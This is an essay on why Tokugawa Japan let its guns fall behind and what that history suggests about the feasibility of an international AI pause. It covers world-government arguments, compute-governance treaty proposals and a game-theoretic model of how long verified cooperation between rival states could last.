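Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, offers a better comparison because he asks what made armies change. Many historians credit guns with creating Europe's large armies and strong states, but guns and governments developed together there, so cause is hard to separate from effect. The new guns reached Japan on a known date, 1543, and Morillo finds that lords there were already building stronger governments and larger infantry forces by then. The Hojo family had an army of 10,000 in 1559, when few soldiers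 carried guns. He concludes that strong governments made guns effective, and that wars between those governments drove military change.

After 1600 Japan's wars ended in a stable settlement and military change almost stopped. Europe never united, so its states went on competing. Morillo's account supports Diamond's contrast between Japan and Europe, but he attributes the slowdown mainly to the end of competition inside Japan. He says the closing of the country around 1640 "simply exaggerated" a change that unification had already made.

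### Unity and distance

Japan's own history separates the effects of isolation and political unification better than a comparison with Europe can. Throughout the sixteenth century, Japan was as much an island, and as far from Portugal, as it was under the Tokugawa. Yet while rival lords divided the country, they took up guns within a generation. Any lord who refused them risked defeat by a neighbour, against whom the sea gave no protection. Production and innovation declined only after one family had beaten the others, so isolation from foreigners was not enough to cause the decline.

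The unity was incomplete, and Morillo calls Tokugawa Japan "a carefully managed federation of states", in which lords kept their own territories and armed men. Rules on weapons differed between domains. The shoguns had to stop the lords from fighting, but they did not need to run every domain directly. They required lords to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and restricted their fortifications. Sendai's hidden gun works suggests that at least one lord was not sure the peace would last.

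Diamond uses "isolation" to mean being cut off from both foreign technology and foreign armies, but Japan was never fully cut off from foreign technology. Dutch traders lived on an artificial island at Nagasaki from 1641 and could have supplied better guns if the shogun had wanted them, but Japan had no enemy that would have made him want them.

Japan's safety depended on more than geography. Japan had landed tens of thousands of gunners in Korea in the 1590s, so a large army could cross the sea, at least between Korea and Japan. Perrin thought foreigners left Japan alone partly because they considered it too strong to invade. If he was right, Japan could neglect its guns partly because it had recently used so many. The government's limits on foreign trade and travel also kept outsiders at a distance, and only a government that controlled the whole coast could enforce them.

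The lack of foreign enemies still mattered. If a well-armed neighbour had threatened Japan in 1700, the shogunate would have had a reason to buy flintlocks and to let its lords buy them too. No domestic rival forced the shogun to modernise because the country was unified, and Japan's distance from other powers helps to explain why no foreign rival did so before the nineteenth century.

### Rearmament after 1853

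The shogunate saw the danger when Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, dates the introduction of Western-style gunnery to the years after that war. Commodore Perry's arrival in 1853 made the need urgent. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 guns, and contracted gunnery teachers had produced 8,000 by 1861. Japan could move this fast because it had kept people who knew how to make and use guns. It had also kept old weapons, and after 1868 the new Meiji government converted thousands of stored matchlocks and used them against rebellious samurai.

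Catching up with the best foreign weapons was harder. Most of the guns that Japan copied in the 1850s were smooth-barreled muskets, but Western armies were then adopting rifles, which have grooved barrels that spin the bullet. Hoya reproduces the results of a test in which twenty men fired ten shots each at a target 6 feet high and 20 feet wide. At 100 yards, 74.5% of musket shots and 94.5% of rifle shots hit the target. At 400 yards, 4.5% of musket shots and 52.5% of rifle shots did. Much of this gap was new. Rifles became standard in Western armies only around the middle of the century, so Japan would still have had to rearm even if it had kept pace until 1840.

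Japanese workshops planned to copy an American rifle in 1861, but they could not make the largest modern cannon or the breech-loaders that soon followed, which are loaded from the rear of the barrel. Japan had to import both. In 1865 the southern domain of Satsuma held a contest between old and new guns. Its matchlock experts mostly missed a metal target at 200 yards, and their few hits barely marked it. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader drove every bullet halfway into the metal.

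By then Japanese lords were preparing to fight one another again, and change sped up. In 1866, soldiers from Choshu, another powerful domain, fought the shogunate's allies with new breech-loading rifles, spreading out and firing from cover. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Reformers from the two domains led the army that defeated the shogunate's remaining forces in the civil war of 1868 and 1869.

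## From Diamond's argument to the feasibility of an AI pause

Diamond's explanation of why Europe kept its guns and ocean-going ships suggests an argument about AI:

1. If a society gives up a powerful technology and its rivals don't, the rivals will overtake or conquer it, unless it takes the technology up again.
2. No state today is isolated from its rivals, and no authority governs all states.
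3. So an AI pause will fail unless something supplies the missing unity.

People who accept this could conclude either that a pause is infeasible, because nothing could supply the necessary unity, or that anyone who wants a pause should also want a world authority, because it could supply that unity. Both conclusions assume that rivals will stop together only if an authority above them orders it, which Diamond never argued.

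Hardly anyone seems to have drawn on Diamond to make this argument. Writers on AI who argue from rivalry between states, or who cite the Ming fleets as a warning, generally don't mention him.

A pause would also differ from the cases he describes, because nobody would have to give up the AI they already had. The closest parallel is Tokugawa Japan, which kept its matchlocks and went two centuries before having outdated guns put it in danger. A country that paused AI on its own would probably have much less time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who favour a halt, think that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

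### The case for a world government

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably need a world government to sustain it. He compared the problem to that of tax havens. Governments would collect more if they all taxed capital at a high minimum rate, but any country that undercuts the rest attracts their capital. Tax havens have survived several international attempts to eliminate them. Barnett thought a country that broke an AI pause could gain far more, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

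The comparison is weak because a country can become a tax haven by passing a law, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, and powerful states could cut off the supply. Barnett argues that this obstacle will shrink. He suggested, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs). That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023.

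The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Barnett calculated that even if a ban raised the price of hardware by 1,000%, ordinary progress might cancel the increase in a decade. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation needed. By one estimate he cites, the amount needed for a given result in computer vision halves about every nine months, and at that rate a training run would need roughly a ten-thousandth as much after ten years. Small teams can find better algorithms, so stopping this progress would mean monitoring researchers and policing what they publish. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he called the conclusion uncertain.

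Those rates come from industries where people were paying for improvements. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who replied to Barnett and others in 2023, expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere. A ban that made chips far more expensive would presumably also reduce sales, leaving less money to develop better ones. Barnett's estimate of a decade is therefore probably too short, but costs would still fall, and more people would become able to break a pause.

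Barnett opposed campaigning for an indefinite pause partly because he thought the campaign might succeed. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He pointed out that governments often extend temporary measures, as Germany did when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a lasting phase-out.

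### Fear of the authority itself

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, thought in 2023 that states were unlikely to agree on a global pause. Each could gain a great deal by refusing to sign or by cheating, and AI would be far more useful to them than the chemical weapons they have banned. If they did agree, she feared that the institutions enforcing the pause would raise the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. These views are consistent, but proof that inspectors could reliably detect forbidden AI work would weaken her doubt that a pause is possible and might strengthen her fear of tyranny.

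The investor Peter Thiel worries mostly about the authority. Lonsdale quotes him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* as calling "one-world governance" people's default political solution to existential risks. In a conversation recorded for the Hoover Institution, Thiel weighed fears of Armageddon against the dangers of a world government.

Thiel's fullest version of the argument is theological. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe describe the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who uses dangers such as AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping power. On this view, researchers who call for treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums are unknowingly building the machinery the Antichrist would need. Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel,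 and that nobody can discuss a rule's merits in good faith once its supporters are cast as the Antichrist's foot soldiers.

Even without the theology, Thiel still has to explain how a treaty would lead to a world ruler. Treaties have limited nuclear tests since 1963 without producing a world government. But an AI pause might need much more intrusive inspection, and some of its supporters share his worry. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible courses for AI and favour an internationally coordinated halt. They still give it a medium risk of locking in something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. They give the same rating to leaving AI mostly to private companies, and a higher one to a race for control by the American government.

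Belrose and Thiel share Diamond's concern about decisions that bind everyone. Anyone persuaded by Diamond's argument about political unity therefore has a reason to distrust the authority that the argument about AI seems to require.

Even a feasible pause could do more harm than good. A Human Progress essay, written after technology leaders called in March 2023 for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, uses Ming China as a warning. By its account, the Ming rulers, humiliated by Mongol conquest, chose stability over innovation, burned Zheng He's fleet, and left China trying to catch up with the West for centuries. The essay concludes that a pause could set the United States back for decades.

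If the essay is right about China, a halt can last far too long, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that a halt must fail. But the essay relies on an older account in which China withdrew from the sea. Private trade continued, so the end of the fleets is a poor measure of the harm a halt does. The warning that America would fall behind also assumes that other countries would not pause.

### Restraint without a world state

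Heninger thinks people underrate how boring a successful ban can be. His main example is American nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants were no longer worth building, and the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Progress slowed abroad too, and countries that still build reactors mostly use designs that date back to before 1970. None of this required a world government, and other industries continued as before.

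His other cases include geoengineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research, and the genetic modification of people, which one researcher in China carried out before the authorities arrested him. He also lists the end of the Ming fleets, which he says delayed colonialism worldwide by about fifty years. He is unsure whether colonialism counts as a technology. The fleets also sailed mainly for tribute, so it is far from clear that China would have colonised anywhere if the voyages had continued.

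Most of these cases don't test the claim that rivals will take advantage of a country that holds back. A country that turns down nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead, and doing so doesn't enable a neighbour to conquer it. Weapons are a better test, but their record is mixed. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and nobody has tested a bigger bomb than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. But the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned their development.

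Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to follow the pattern of nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because the economic and military gains are so large. In a 2023 review of whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, they judged regulation unlikely to prevent such growth, though they did not rule it out. They found few precedents for holding back a technology that could raise output tenfold. The closest they discuss is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, workers left anyway, and smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad. By the 1840s the bans seemed futile, and the government repealed them.

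England wanted to keep the machines for itself, and other countries wanted to get them. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether states would respect a limit they had all accepted, but better evidence of how technology leaks. A trained AI model is easier to smuggle than a spinning machine, and whoever steals one can copy it for almost nothing, so a country that pauses cannot assume its rivals will have to discover everything for themselves.

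### From forty courts to two powers

Frontier AI has fewer decision-makers than there were courts Columbus could petition. If only two powers matter and each independently has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 19%. Both also fear losing control of their own AI. If they made a shared decision half the time and decided independently the other half, the chance would fall to 14.5%.

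These numbers overstate a pause's chances. Two governments that expect AI to bring wealth and military power are probably each much more than 10% likely to continue, and at 50% each, the chance that at least one does is 75%. The number of actors won't stay at two either. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, an American and Chinese pause would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. With ten actors at 10% each, the chance that someone continues is 65%. Matthew Barnett's argument about falling costs leads to much the same conclusion, because cheaper training increases the number of actors who could continue.

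The arithmetic also treats each court's decision as independent, but governments deciding about AI watch one another, and this matters more than the number of actors. Much of the pressure to continue comes from fear that the other side will, so both would be more likely to stop if each could be confident that the other had.

### Agreements between rivals

A verified agreement is meant to create that confidence without a central authority. The parties enforce it themselves, and each stays in because it can check on the others and respond if they cheat. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons on terms they could check, and that nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Verified arms agreements are rare, partly because the openness that reassures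 a rival can also expose military secrets.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, have drafted an agreement of this kind. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip) or the equivalent would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would help find existing chips, and inspectors would check what the chips were doing.

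The ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation to train. Matthew Barnett thought developers might eventually train human-level AI with the amount the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues recognise that better algorithms could defeat a limit on computation, so they would also restrict some AI research and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. They want these restrictions to be narrow, but Barnett predicted that a long pause would need this kind of monitoring.

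The draft treaty would give the United States and China more power than other countries, though it wouldn't create a world government. The two would start as the only members of its executive council, and each would use its own intelligence services to check on the other. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their AI projects. A small country that didn't want to join might therefore see little difference between the treaty and a central authority, even though the two leading powers would have agreed to it.

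In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building more of the enforcement into the chips. Their "Compute Pause Button" includes hardware that cannot exceed a set amount of computation, a global register of chips and their users, and quotas on chip production. They admit some of the hardware isn't ready, and suggest that experts regularly revise the limits as algorithms improve. They took most of their mechanisms from earlier work by Scher and a colleague, so the two proposals don't independently support the approach.

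Neither group assumes governments are ready to sign. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist.

### Time to respond

Inspections are little use if a party can cheat and win before anyone acts on the findings. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time the parties would have. In his example, a follower starts six months behind a leader. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to absorb as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

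In the simplest version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, the gap when the leader halts is *G*, and absorbing ideas closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. The catch-up time is then

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the pace of research every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore works faster. It needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

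Gan then works out when both countries would still choose to cooperate. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time. If the other side catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting away with it is no more than

(2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 68%.

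If monitors discover cheating an average of *m* times a month, the chance that they miss it for *w* months is *e*^(−*mw*). Keeping this chance at or below 68% requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, so a shorter window needs more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which limits *m* to 0.0556. The shortest window that meets both conditions is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

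The date moves a long way when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

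The last row suggests that a pause would be harder to police between close rivals than between a clear leader and follower, which matters for an agreement between the United States and China. A follower with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. Even in that case, halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, at least at the start. For comparison, the AI Futures Project proposes in Plan A that the two countries pause for five years from 2035.

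Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. His standard for deterrence is also modest, since a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would still get away with it 68% of the time. A government that thought its survival was at stake would surely want a better chance of catching cheaters. The result also depends on how much a temporary lead is worth. In one run, a follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting.

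The threat to restart development may also be weak. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after it caught a rival cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

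The window shrinks regardless of the exact payoffs, but only if computing power keeps growing, as Gan assumes. If the parties also stopped adding chips, the catch-up time in his model would stay the same throughout the pause. The production quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could slow or stop the growth in computing power. They would also reduce a danger that Belrose raised, that AI would leap ahead when a pause ended because developers could suddenly use years of hardware improvements. But she thought governments would find hardware much harder to pause than software, because chips have so many other uses.
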